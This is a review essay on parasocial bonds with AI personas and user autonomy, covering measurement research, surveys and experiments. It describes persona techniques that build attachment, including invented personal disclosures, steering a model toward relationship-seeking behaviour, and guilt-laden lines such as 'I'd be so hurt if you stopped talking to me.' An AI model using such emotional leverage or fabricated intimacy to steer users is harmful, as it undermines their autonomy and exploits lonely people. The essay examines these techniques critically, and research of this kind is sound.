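# Parasocial attachment to AI personas and its effects on user autonomy

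## Parasocial relationships, AI personas and autonomy: the background

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond that a person forms with a media figure who does not know them. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea in a 1956 article in the journal *Psychiatry* about radio and television hosts. The hosts talked to a mass audience as if to one visitor in the living room, and viewers came to feel that they knew them. People now form similar bonds with characters that artificial intelligence (AI) systems generate, and these characters reply to them. Two newer questions are whether such a bond changes what a person decides about medicine, money or closing the app, and whether the decision is then still the person's own.

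### Intimacy at a distance

The hosts worked hard to create what Horton and Wohl called "intimacy at a distance". *Our Unseen Friend* (Conner, 2015), a study of the folk singer Woody Guthrie's years on Los Angeles radio, describes their techniques. A host kept up a flow of small talk, as though answering an "invisible interlocutor". He treated his supporting cast as close friends, so that the viewer felt like one of the group. Dave Garroway, a television host who started in radio, recalled pretending to chat with a friend over a drink late in the evening. Guthrie was using the method in the late 1930s, nearly twenty years before Horton and Wohl published their theory. He and his co-host Maxine Crissman called the listener "our Unseen Friend", begged for letters, and closed the show by singing that they would not forget whoever was out there. A decade later Jean King went on air as the Lonesome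 Gal and spoke to each listener as a girlfriend would, which is similar to what some AI companies now sell.

Horton and Wohl called the bond "inevitably one-sided" because the host could only suggest that the feeling was mutual (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). In *Parasoziale Interaktion*, Hippel (2003) explains that, for Horton and Wohl, the decisive difference from ordinary social life was the lack of real mutuality. The viewer's freedom to leave at any moment, with no duty to keep the relationship going, was only a difference of degree. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, but they cannot create a new one or change one they have. Hosts get no information about how a viewer is reacting and have to guess. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, also describes the interaction as one-way, since the persona's actions reach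 the viewer but the viewer's reactions don't reach the persona.

On Hippel's reading, Horton and Wohl saw these bonds as a normal product of how broadcasting works, not as a sign of illness or delusion, and usually as an addition to friendships. They knew of extreme cases in which the bond replaced other company, but did not build their theory around them. Hippel complains that many later researchers did, and so missed what viewers gain, such as the chance to try out a role without having to present themselves to anyone. Researchers could easily repeat this mistake with AI, since newspapers tend to report the worst cases.

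Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, distinguishes parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships, two experiences that people conflate in everyday usage. Parasocial interaction is the sense of give and take with a figure during exposure, as when a viewer says "good evening" back to a newsreader, and it ends with the programme. A parasocial relationship continues between encounters. The reference entry *parasocial interaction* describes a viewer who misses a news anchor on the anchor's days off, recommends the programme to friends as if introducing somebody, and can feel grief when the anchor retires. Either experience can occur alone, as when people answer a newsreader they never think of again or miss a presenter whose show ended years ago.

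### AI personas

An AI persona is the character an AI system presents: its name, voice, manner, stated history and attitude to the user. One model can present thousands of personas at once. The products differ mainly in who writes the character and why.

Companion apps such as Replika sell a persona that offers friendship, romance or emotional support. Platforms such as Character.AI let users write their own characters, often modelled on celebrities or fictional figures, and share them with strangers. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* looks at fans who talk to versions of media figures they already like. An actor generally has no way to address one particular fan, whereas nearly everything the chatbot version says is addressed to the fan using it. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built for many tasks, but each has a recognisable manner, and some people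 use them for company. These categories overlap, since Character.AI is also a companion service and a user can tell an assistant to play a boyfriend.

It matters who wrote the character because that bears on who chose to create the bond. A company that sells a romantic persona intends users to become attached to it. An amateur may have written the seductive lines of a user-made character. Attachment to an assistant can be a side effect of making it pleasant to use.

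Forster uses Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to ask whether "parasocial" is still the right word for a figure that replies, and reports that most contributors to the handbook refuse to sort experiences as either social or parasocial. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* likewise places character chatbots somewhere between the two. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, which deals with companion apps, suggests that immediate, personal replies may strengthen the impression of reciprocity. An AI persona restores much of what is missing in Hippel's account, since the user's words reach it and the user can steer the relationship. However, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, point out that a celebrity has stakes in the audience, including an income that depends on meeting its expectations, while a representation of a person has no stakes or responsibilities.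 A bond with an AI persona is one-sided in this narrower sense.

### How a language model holds a character

A language model generates text piece by piece, each time computing a likely continuation of the text so far. To give it a character, an operator usually places instructions before the conversation, where the user normally does not see them. They might describe Maya, a 27-year-old nurse from Leeds who is warm, teases a little and likes to hear about the user's day. The model then continues the conversation as it would continue a script with Maya in it. If the operator rewrites the instructions to describe someone else, the model writes its next reply as the new character.

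A few lines of description are enough to give a model a persona because of how it was trained. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing how nurses, flirts and old friends talk. Companies then train it further on people's approval of its replies. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that this approval typically comes from brief, isolated conversations, whereas people go on using the models for a long time. A manner that people like in the first five minutes can end up in the product without anyone having asked how they would respond to it over a year.

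The same researchers showed that a developer can adjust that manner without rebuilding the model. They found a direction in a model's internal numerical state that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model, Llama-3.1-70B, was generating text. At full strength, adding it made the model warm and social, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose in step with the amount added, and the text remained almost as coherent. Kirk and colleagues preferred this method to written instructions partly because users can talk a model out of following its instructions.

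A model on its own keeps nothing about a user between conversations, so a persona's memory comes mostly from the surrounding software, which saves old messages, or short notes on them, and adds them to the model's input before it replies. If a woman mentions on Monday that her sister is having an operation, and the app saves this, the persona can ask on Thursday how it went. It may seem to her that someone had been thinking about her sister in the meantime.

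Maeda and Quan-Haase describe how a chatbot's "I", its paraphrases and its follow-up questions lead people to fill in missing context and to experience separate outputs as one continuing partner. Habitual politeness, play or absorption is enough to produce this effect, without any delusion. Part of their account is out of date, because they describe chatbots as unable to reconstruct a shared context, and systems with stored histories now do a fair amount of that. If anything, this strengthens their main point, because users have fewer gaps to fill.

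### How many people do this

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked its 2,028 participants, a census-representative sample of UK adults, about their past use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. For this, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used products designed for companionship. (These two figures are presumably shares of the users, since 68% exceeds 33%.) Younger people were more likely to have used AI this way, and heavy AI users were eleven times as likely as others. The 33% may be somewhat high because participants had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, so they may have been keener on chatbots than UK adults in general, even though the sample matched the census on demographics.

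In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts also surveyed British users. They found that 31% of regular language model users had turned to the models for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with a decision, and a quarter had at least occasionally used them for meaningful conversation. The 31% and 33% figures are close partly by luck, because the first is a share of regular users and the second a share of adults. Kirk and colleagues cite much higher figures for teenagers, with reports of companion use as high as 70% in the United States, though that figure probably depends a good deal on what the question counts as a companion.

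The drop from 33% in a year to 4% in a day suggests that most of this use is occasional, and a person who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad week may not have formed a bond with it. Given the split between products, safeguards that cover only companion apps would miss most of the people who use AI in this way, although they might reach many of the most attached.

### Autonomy as four questions

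Autonomy means making choices for reasons one can examine and endorse, with real freedom to choose otherwise. Influence alone does not show that someone's autonomy has suffered, since friends, doctors and parents influence people all the time, mostly without harm. If a persona that a man has talked to every night for months recommends a sleep supplement, four questions help to decide whether his autonomy has suffered.

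- Can he notice the influence? He may see the recommendation and have no idea that the maker of the supplement paid for it, or that the persona's fond tone is a setting.
- Does it appeal to reasons? "This helped in two trials, and here are the side effects" gives him something to check. "I'd feel so much better if you took it" puts the weight on his affection.
- Would he endorse it on reflection? If he learned how the recommendation came about, he might shrug, or he might feel used.
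- Can he leave at reasonable cost? Horton and Wohl's viewer could switch off the set and the host would never know. A man who would lose months of shared history, and the only company he has at night, is less free to go.

The answers to these questions can support different conclusions. Suppose someone sets up a persona to nag her affectionately about her blood-pressure tablets. The persona influences her largely through feeling, but she can see the influence, she asked for it, and she can turn it off, so it is hard to find a loss of autonomy. Philosophers disagree about how much weight each question deserves, and the hard cases are those where a person happily endorses an influence that has shaped what they endorse.

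### Three claims that are easy to merge

Public debate about AI companions tends to conflate three claims: that people become attached to AI personas, that people follow advice from AI, and that they follow it because they are attached. The third could be false even if the first two are true.

In *parasocial interaction*, a viewer who misses a news anchor also trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's. The fondness may have produced the trust, but if the anchor has been right for twenty years, that reliability could have produced both. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Lonely people might be more inclined to bond with a persona and also have fewer others to ask for advice, and someone whose assistant gave good advice in a crisis might become attached afterwards.

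There is also some evidence that trust in AI advice does not need a bond. In Enock and Margetts's survey 67% of respondents trusted language models for information about health, and 38% trusted them for advice on personal relationships. Only 31% of regular users had sought personal or emotional support from them at all. The bases differ, but many of the people who trust the health information can hardly be attached to its source. (Trusting information is also some way short of acting on it.)

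The same applies to disclosure of personal information. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* distinguishes perceived closeness, trust and attachment from what users do. Someone may tell an assistant more because they feel close to it or because it asked them to elaborate, and the transcript could look the same in both cases.

Some measures don't separate attachment from its possible effects. Kirk and colleagues count "reliance" as one marker of attachment, and measure it with items that include wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it gave. A rise in that score could mean a stronger bond, more advice-taking, or both. To test the third claim directly, an experiment would have to change how attached people become while keeping the advice the same, and then record what they do. A randomised trial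 comparing a warm persona with a cold one doesn't quite do this, because a warm manner might make advice more persuasive on first meeting, before any attachment has formed.

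## How bonds with media figures form, and what carries over to an AI that answers

Researchers can't assign people long-term bonds with media figures, so most of what they know comes from asking people about bonds they already have. These reports are weak evidence of what the bonds cause, and somewhat better evidence of how they start. Researchers have also disagreed for decades about how to measure these bonds, and the same disagreement affects studies of AI personas.

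### How a bond starts

On television, a bond seems to start with the viewer's sense that the figure is talking to them. Tilo Hartmann, in a chapter of Forster's handbook, traces this to how people respond to anyone. When they notice another mind, they automatically try to work out what it is attending to and what it intends. If a host faces the camera and says how nice it is to see you again, the viewer naturally senses that the host is aware of them. A viewer can feel this while knowing that the host sees only a camera.

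Viewers can feel involved with a media figure who hasn't singled them out. Hartmann describes an experiment by Wulf and colleagues on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, in which a streamer thanked viewers by username, thanked them all together, or did neither. Viewers thanked by name felt most involved in a two-way exchange, and their impression was accurate. But viewers thanked as a group also felt more involved than those who weren't thanked. Dai and Walther found that just watching an online performer talk with other users made people feel closer to the performer.

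Tukachinsky and Stever proposed in 2019 that parasocial relationships develop through five stages, much as relationships between people do. At first, people find the figure attractive, compare themselves with the figure and want to know more. Commitment, detailed knowledge and emotional bonding come later. The model is sensible but has little evidence behind it. For decades researchers measured each bond only once, and some results from the few studies that followed people over time don't fit the model.

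An AI persona addresses the user directly from the first message, whereas a broadcaster had to simulate direct address. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, set out how closeness might grow from there. The chatbot's features shape how social it seems to the user, this impression shapes how the user talks to it, and these conversations produce attachment. In their example, a woman tells a companion chatbot something that matters to her, gets an empathetic reply, and begins to expect understanding from it. After enough of these conversations, she may also come to see herself as someone who deserves support. The sequence probably runs in both directions, as Rupprechter and colleagues accept, because a user who is already attached will talk to the chatbot differently.

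### Two scales for two experiences

The standard instrument in the field is the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which Rubin, Perse and Powell published in 1985. They asked people how far they agreed with 20 statements about a favourite newscaster. Despite the scale's name, most of the statements concern a lasting bond, such as "I think my favorite newscaster is like an old friend." A few concern interaction during viewing, such as "I sometimes make remarks to my favorite newscaster during the newscast."

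In 2011 Hartmann and Goldhoorn published a separate scale for the sense of mutual awareness during viewing. People watch a clip and then rate six statements about how it felt, including that the person on screen "knew I was there" and "reacted to what I said or did". Scores go up when a performer talks to the camera, as they should, and stay low for ordinary drama. People tend to agree least with the statement that the performer reacted to them.

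Before this, a published finding about "parasocial interaction" could concern friendship with a newsreader, a brief sense of contact during the news, or some blend of the two. Two teams could get opposite results and both be right, because they had used different questionnaire items under the same name. In 2016, Dibble and colleagues tested what the older scale measures. Its scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 with a measure of parasocial friendship, but at only 0.44 to 0.54 with Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The handbook's chapter on methods concludes that the older scale is a valid measure of relationships but has a misleading name, which seems right.

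The old findings are therefore usable if they are relabeled by what they measured. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024) did this in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, a review of 281 studies from 2016 to 2020. They classified studies labeled as interaction research under relationships if the studies had measured a relationship. The 1985 scale was still by far the most popular, used in 86 studies compared with 13 for Hartmann and Goldhoorn's.

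One of the scale's 20 statements measures both the bond and an effect of the bond, a flaw that matters more for the question of influence. The statement is that when the newscaster shows feelings about a story, it helps the viewer make up their own mind. A single item can't explain much by itself, especially since researchers often drop items (of 105 studies that used the scale, only 36% used the full long or short version). But Kirk and colleagues' reliance measure for AI has the same flaw, since it counts acting on the AI's advice as a sign of attachment.

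### What the pooled results show

*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 120 studies spanning four decades. Parasocial relationships correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes and with perceived similarity to the figure, which also helps friendships between people to form. The link with social deficiencies was not significant, which counts against the popular picture of fans as people who have nobody else. Tukachinsky and colleagues take this as support for the view that parasocial relationships extend people's social lives rather than replace them.

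They also found that interaction and relationship correlated only moderately, which supports treating them as distinct. But the two did not differ in their effects on persuasive outcomes. The bond itself may not be what persuades people if a passing sense of contact is linked to persuasion about as strongly as a bond of many years.

Stein et al. point out in *Feeling better* that the same meta-analysis, though it found no relation with loneliness in general, found a strong one with more immediate social needs. For example, someone with plenty of friends might still put on a favourite podcast after a bad day.

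Loneliness may matter more in bonds with AI companions than in bonds with media figures. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the companion, though how strongly depended on the user's attachment insecurity and age. This may be because a companion can ask a lonely user how the day went, which a television host can't do. The difference may also come from the sample, since a survey of active users leaves out people who tried a companion app and lost interest. A single survey also can't show whether the loneliness came before the intimacy.

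Influencers fall somewhere between television and AI. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) combined 52 effect sizes from 17 studies. Stronger engagement was associated both with better outcomes, such as well-being (r = 0.38, 95% CI 0.18 to 0.55), and with worse ones, such as distress and addictive social media use (r = 0.24, 95% CI 0.08 to 0.38). Engagement shares about 14% of its variation with the better outcomes and about 6% with the worse ones, though the wide confidence intervals make these figures uncertain.

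The two results don't contradict each other, since a teenager may feel better for following someone and also find it hard to put the phone down. Li and colleagues found larger correlations for interaction than for relationships (0.56 against 0.22), and larger ones in Eastern than in Western samples (0.61 against 0.29). These comparisons split only 17 studies into smaller groups, so they are better treated as tentative, but they still make it unwise to quote a single figure for how parasocial bonds affect people.

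This literature also doesn't represent the whole population. Of the studies Schramm and colleagues reviewed, 59% used surveys and 25% used experiments. In studies of individuals, the largest group of samples had an average age between 18 and 24, and only about 1% of samples were of older adults. All-female samples made up 11% and all-male samples less than 1%. With so little research on how older adults bond with media figures, it is hard to predict how they will respond to companion apps.

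### Why a bond might persuade

Parasocial bonds likely influence people partly by making a media figure seem more credible. PsyPost's *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers persuasive power study suggests* describes a study by Balaban and colleagues in which people with stronger parasocial relationships found an influencer more trustworthy and expert. Those judgments were associated with a greater intention to buy what the influencer advertised.

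A bond might also lower resistance to persuasion. People often argue silently with an advertisement ("you're paid to say that"), which psychologists call counterarguing, but someone who is enjoying a favourite host's company may not. The bond might also reduce reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to threaten their freedom to choose. People may hear "You should really see a doctor about that" as an order from a stranger but as concern from a familiar voice.

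Which of these is at work matters for autonomy. A listener who trusts a radio doctor because her advice has held up for years has a reason he could state and check. A listener who has merely stopped arguing back has missed a chance to examine the advice and probably won't notice.

Bonds can also backfire. Maeda and Quan-Haase describe Lonelygirl15, a YouTube series of the mid-2000s that viewers took for a real girl's video diary. When viewers learned that she was an actress, some attacked her for her "fake identity". Much of a parasocial figure's influence presumably depends on the audience believing that the figure is sincere. AI personas may be an odd case, because most users know from the start that the character is artificial and some become fond of it anyway.

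The bond correlates with persuasion, but as with the trusted news anchor, the correlation doesn't show whether the bond or the good advice came first, or whether something else produced both. Interest in the influencer's topic could be a common cause, since Balaban and colleagues found that following an influencer was not enough for a strong bond to develop, and people also needed to be interested in the topic. A keen cyclist might grow fond of a cycling influencer and buy the pump she recommends, but he might have bought a similar one from a catalogue anyway.

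Experiments have been of limited help. Researchers can randomly assign viewers to watch a performer who looks into the camera or one who looks away, but this mostly changes the momentary sense of contact. A lasting bond is much harder to assign. AI makes this easier because a researcher can choose which persona each person talks to for a month.

### A host, an influencer and a persona

How much of this research applies to AI depends on which features of the media figure produced the results. The figures differ in at least four properties.

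| | Television host | Influencer | AI persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer? | No | A few followers, some of the time | Yes, practically every message |
| Does it adapt? | To a guess about the audience | Mostly to followers as a group, through comments and polls | To each user, within a single conversation |
| Does it know you? | No | Rarely, beyond a rough idea of the typical follower | It can draw on whatever the software stores about you |
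| Does it have anything at stake? | Income and reputation | Income and reputation | Nothing of its own, though its maker has revenue at stake |

An influencer with a million followers can't write back to most of them. Hartmann suggests that many followers feel they have had an exchange with the influencer when they never have, partly because they see the influencer reply to others. An AI persona can reply to everyone who writes to it. Rupprechter and colleagues note that it may even be more responsive than a human friend, because a chatbot almost never leaves a message unanswered, as people sometimes do.

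In all three cases, one side knows more about the other, but it isn't always the same side. A fan knows a great deal about an influencer, who may not know that the fan exists. With an AI persona, whose past is fictional, the user supplies most of the true information, such as details about their sister, job or blood pressure.

The difference in stakes matters most for advice. An influencer who recommends something worthless risks losing the audience she makes her living from, which gives her some reason to be careful. A persona loses nothing if its advice is bad. The company behind it might, but users may not connect the character with the company, and the company can quickly rewrite the character. So a bond with a persona could plausibly give its advice the same persuasive advantage as an influencer's, with less incentive to make that advice good. Nobody seems to have tested this.

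### Whether "parasocial" is still the right word

Maeda and Quan-Haase think that a bond with an AI that answers is still parasocial. They argue that a chat consists of two one-way lines of communication, one of which is a series of statistical functions, and that it feels reciprocal because of the context users fill in.

This is hard to reconcile with what current systems do. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an assistant Borges built on Anthropic's model Claude. Liv checked his calendar, spotted a clash, looked up a restaurant's cancellation policy and suggested another day, adding that the forecast was better then. Whether or not a machine can mean what it says, Liv was responding to his situation.

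Borges and Gill still use the word "parasocial". They argue that, however capable the model is, people are giving social standing to something that can't return it, even when they know it can't. Replies change how the relationship feels but don't change this asymmetry. For example, when the AI persona Liv took part in Borges's group chats, a friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. In their view, Liv could disappoint the friend but couldn't be disappointed by her. They add that a new name would hide the continuity with earlier research. Their evidence comes from two months of one builder's experience and twelve interviews, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

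Hartmann objects that this stretches the concept too far. He defines parasocial interaction as the illusion of a two-way exchange. A television viewer who feels that the host "reacted to what I said or did" is mistaken, but a chatbot does react to what its user says. He argues that researchers who call a chat parasocial because the software only seems social are relabelling human–computer interaction, a field that already has theories of why people treat machines as social.

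Liu's 2025 scoping review, as Borges and Gill summarise it, warns researchers against applying the parasocial concept uncritically to chatbots, which reply and adapt more than Horton and Wohl's one-sided model allows. It also warns that this responsiveness can lead researchers to treat the exchange as more reciprocal and social than it is.

The choice of word matters in practice because researchers who borrow the concept tend to borrow its questionnaires. Rupprechter and colleagues criticise a scale for users of the companion app Replika that includes both "My Replika is like a friend" and a statement that interactions with it are reciprocal. A study that used this scale to predict attachment reported a standardised coefficient of 0.74, which is very large for this kind of research. Rupprechter and colleagues think it was so high because the scale already measured the relationship it was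 supposed to predict. When researchers instead measured what users did in their chats, the association fell to about 0.20.

The smaller figure is more believable, but it isn't necessarily the true one. Two questionnaires filled in by the same person on the same day will agree more than a questionnaire and a chat log, whatever the underlying relation is. Some users may also feel close without saying much. Still, a very high correlation between "parasocial interaction" and attachment to a chatbot may mean only that the researchers asked the same thing twice.

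Hartmann's objection seems right about parasocial interaction, where the issue was whether anybody replied. It has less force against parasocial relationships. Rupprechter and colleagues themselves write that users infer care and intimacy on the other side, and they call this an "illusion of mutuality", citing Horton and Wohl. The two camps largely agree on the facts but disagree about how much researchers may borrow from seventy years of work on figures who couldn't answer. The results on similarity and persuasion look like reasonable starting guesses for AI, but the old questionnaires need rebuilding before they can be used.

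### Whether it is attachment

Some researchers go further and treat the bond as attachment in the psychological sense, like that between children and parents or between adult partners. Strictly, this means that a person seeks closeness to a particular figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base for facing the world, and suffers when separated from it. An AI persona that answers kindly at three in the morning and can refer back to last week's panic attack might fill this role, which a newsreader could hardly do.

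*Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* reports the attachment theorists' account of how this comes about. Over several stages the user builds a stable inner picture of the AI as a reliable figure. This is what attachment theory would predict from consistent care, and a persona can be more consistent than any parent. *Human-AI attachment* adds that AI responds to people's needs without criticism and without the social risks of a human relationship. (It calls the resulting bonds parasocial as well, so the two descriptions don't exclude each other.)

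*Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, an integrative review, finds the strongest support for AI as a "safe haven", or source of comfort, citing the therapeutic chatbots Woebot and Wysa, which reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. This is limited evidence of attachment, since breathing exercises can also reduce anxiety without people becoming attached to them. Evidence on separation comes mainly from users who posted about their grief and anger when companies changed their AI companions. It is suggestive, but these users are unlikely to be typical.

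Researchers have also begun to build scales for attachment to AI. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. Its three dimensions are emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Closeness includes comfort, but neither a secure base nor distress at separation is among the dimensions. A high score therefore shows that someone feels close to an AI and perhaps prefers it to human company, but not whether the bond is attachment in the strict sense.

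In a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Impram, Szabo and colleagues concluded that the 12 studies they examined did not establish attachment or addiction in the strict sense. Another review from the same year, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, helps explain how this can happen. It found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, of which only three defined the problem in terms of an emotional bond. The other five looked at attachment-related behaviour but used frameworks from addiction research.

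Attachment and addiction lead to different predictions, so the two shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia argue that chatbot use can show addictive patterns, and UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports their view that chatbot design is partly to blame. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the team analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards and matched what users described, such as preoccupation and failed attempts to quit, with criteria for behavioural addiction. They link these patterns to what they call the genie phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

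Someone could be hooked in this way on an endless supply of made-to-order stories without caring about any character in them, while someone else could love one persona dearly but talk to it for only ten minutes a day. The posts are good evidence that some people are struggling, but they can't show how many, or which of these two patterns is more common. Questionnaires also have limits. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users that classed 76% as lightly to moderately dependent, a figure so high that it probably includes a lot of ordinary use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* is more careful and warns that its measure is neither a diagnosis nor an estimate of how common the problem is.

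A cleaner test would use the fact that attachment figures are hard to replace. If an app swapped a user's persona for another that was just as capable and kind and had the same stored memories, a user who depended on the service should adjust quickly, while one attached to that particular persona should go on missing it. The editorial on irreplaceable AI proposes a similar distinction, but presents it as a proposal, not an established syndrome. No one has run such a test yet. Some users feel strongly attached, but research has not shown that their bond is attachment in the strict sense.

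### What "one-sided" can still mean

Hartmann lists three ways an online encounter can be less mutual than it feels. A follower may wrongly believe that there is an exchange, that the performer is addressing them personally, or that the performer shares their sense of closeness. He had human performers in mind, but the list also works well for AI. A persona does reply, and it writes its reply for that one user, so only the shared closeness is in doubt.

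Rupprechter and colleagues argue that the persona lacks lived experience, real self-disclosure, emotional intent and, for now, the capacity to do otherwise. That last capacity matters in friendship, where a friend's company is valuable partly because the friend could have gone elsewhere. A companion that accepts every invitation gives the user no evidence that it preferred their company to anyone else's.

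None of this requires a settled view on machine consciousness. Even someone who thinks a language model might have experiences has little reason to take a persona's remarks as reports of them. If Maya, the invented nurse from Leeds, writes that she missed the user all day, it is probably because of an operator's instructions.

The bond is also one-sided in that, if it ends, the user may lose companionship, routine and a good listener, while no one else's life gets worse. Control is uneven too, in a way it wasn't with television. The user can steer the conversation and even rewrite the character, but the company that runs the persona decides whether it continues to exist, what it remembers and what it recommends.

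Users often know that an AI persona is a machine and still respond to it as if it were human. Rupprechter and colleagues describe an automatic response to human-like cues that occurs alongside this awareness, and compare it to virtual reality, which can feel real to people who know that it isn't. In research on media figures, Riles and Adams built a scale for what people believe about a figure's regard for its audience, with statements such as "This person cares about their fans." Scores correlated at 0.41 with the strength of the parasocial relationship, so plenty of people feel close to a figure without being especially sure that the figure cares. A similar scale for AI could separate users who think the persona loves them from users who enjoy the conversation without believing that. The two groups may score the same on a measure of closeness, but a sentence like "I'd be so hurt if you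 stopped talking to me" should influence the first group more.

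## How an AI persona's conduct builds trust

Suppose Daniel, who is sleeping badly, opens a companion app one evening and starts talking to Maya, the invented nurse from Leeds. Over five evenings they talk about his brother, whose wedding he skipped, and on the fifth he asks her whether he was wrong to stay away. By then Maya's lines have included most of the cues that researchers think build a bond, and he is inclined to believe her answer, whatever it is.

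"Trust" is an imprecise word for what may be four changes in the user, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

- Liking: he enjoys talking to Maya.
- Felt closeness: she seems to be part of his life. Researchers often measure this by showing people pairs of circles, one for the self and one for the other, and asking which degree of overlap fits.
- Trust in competence: he thinks her advice is good.
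- Warranted trust: he relies on her advice about as much as its quality deserves. No questionnaire for Daniel can measure this, since it depends on Maya as well as on him.

### The greeting

Maya begins with "Hi Daniel, you're up late. How did today go?" The usual explanation for why this works on him is that people treat computers as social actors. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found that people were polite to computers and applied gender norms to them without thinking about it. On this theory, social cues from a machine trigger habits people learned with one another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025) mentions recent evidence that desktop computers are now too mundane to have this effect. Chatbots could also lose it as they become familiar, though they give much stronger social cues than a 1990s PC did.

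Another study by Hwang and colleagues suggests that even a plain chatbot can create a sense of mutual awareness. For four weeks, people who already used Replika or Character.AI chatted weekly with "Study Bot", which was told little more than that it was an AI companion and should listen and reply briefly. The study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the last. From the start, they rated Study Bot about as high as their own companions on Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale for mutual awareness. On the older, seven-point Parasocial Interaction Scale, which mostly measures a bond, they rated Study Bot 0.56 points lower than their own companions in the first week and 0.64 points lower in the fourth.

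Almost any chatbot that answers seems to give people a sense of contact, while something like friendship takes longer or needs more than replies. These participants may have brought habits from their own companions, and a newcomer might react differently. Hwang and colleagues also didn't vary the bot's wording, so we can only guess how much a greeting by name adds.

### Warmth and validation

When Daniel writes that he and his brother no longer speak, Maya replies, "That sounds lonely. No wonder you can't sleep." Psychologists who study couples and friends would say this gives him perceived responsiveness, the sense that the other party understands, accepts and cares about him. Closeness between people tends to grow when one person reveals something and the other responds this way.

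*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026), by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva, reports the most direct test with chatbots. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers had told the chatbot to be warm and human-like, told it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default setting. People felt closer to the warm version, enjoyed it more and thought it more capable of emotion. The default version did about as well as the factual one.

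In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk or personal questions. The personal questions led people to reveal more, but this increased closeness only indirectly, by giving the chatbot more to respond to supportively. The style of the replies mattered more than the topic. If this carries over to Daniel, his closeness to Maya depends more on how she responds than on what he tells her.

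These were single short chats, mostly with young adults. The warm version was also more empathetic, more informal and more like a person than the factual one, all at once. The researchers randomly assigned the reply style and the questions, but they couldn't assign the feeling of being understood, so its role as the link between disclosure and closeness is plausible but less certain than the effect of style.

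### A story about a sister

Maya continues, "I once went a year without speaking to my sister, and I still regret it. What do you miss about him?" She claims an experience of her own, then invites Daniel to share one. He writes three paragraphs about their father's death.

Social penetration theory, which Altman and Taylor published in 1973, would predict this. According to the theory, relationships deepen as people reveal more to each other, in breadth (more topics) and depth (more personal ones). One person's disclosure makes it easier for the other to reciprocate. Maya has no sister, but her sentence can still affect Daniel as a real disclosure would.

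*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) compared disclosures from an AI with disclosures from people. In the study, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes on an exercise that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. They answered eight questions, and after each one they read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small talk and others got "deep talk", such as a question about their most treasured memory. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, either from other students or from Google's PaLM 2, which they had asked to invent six students and answer as them.

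In the first study, all participants thought their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, with an average of 4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-step version of the circles measure. After small talk, the real students scored higher, at 4.33 versus 3.82, but that difference was not significant.

The answers were written in advance, so no partner could respond to what participants wrote. Participants therefore can't have felt closer to the AI because it listened better, which makes this study a useful complement to Telari's experiments. Kleinert and colleagues think they felt closer because the AI disclosed more. Its answers scored 38 on a count of words about the self, emotions and other people, against 32 for the students' answers, and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24). A language model has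 none of a real student's reasons to hold back with a stranger, who might react badly or repeat the story.

This explanation is likely but not proven. Only six AI characters and six students took part as deep-talk partners, and the researchers didn't vary disclosure on its own. Participants' own disclosure should also matter under social penetration theory, but its correlation with closeness was only 0.12 and not significant. Kleinert and colleagues write about it in their discussion as if it were significant. The students were also answering quickly and weren't trying to make a friend.

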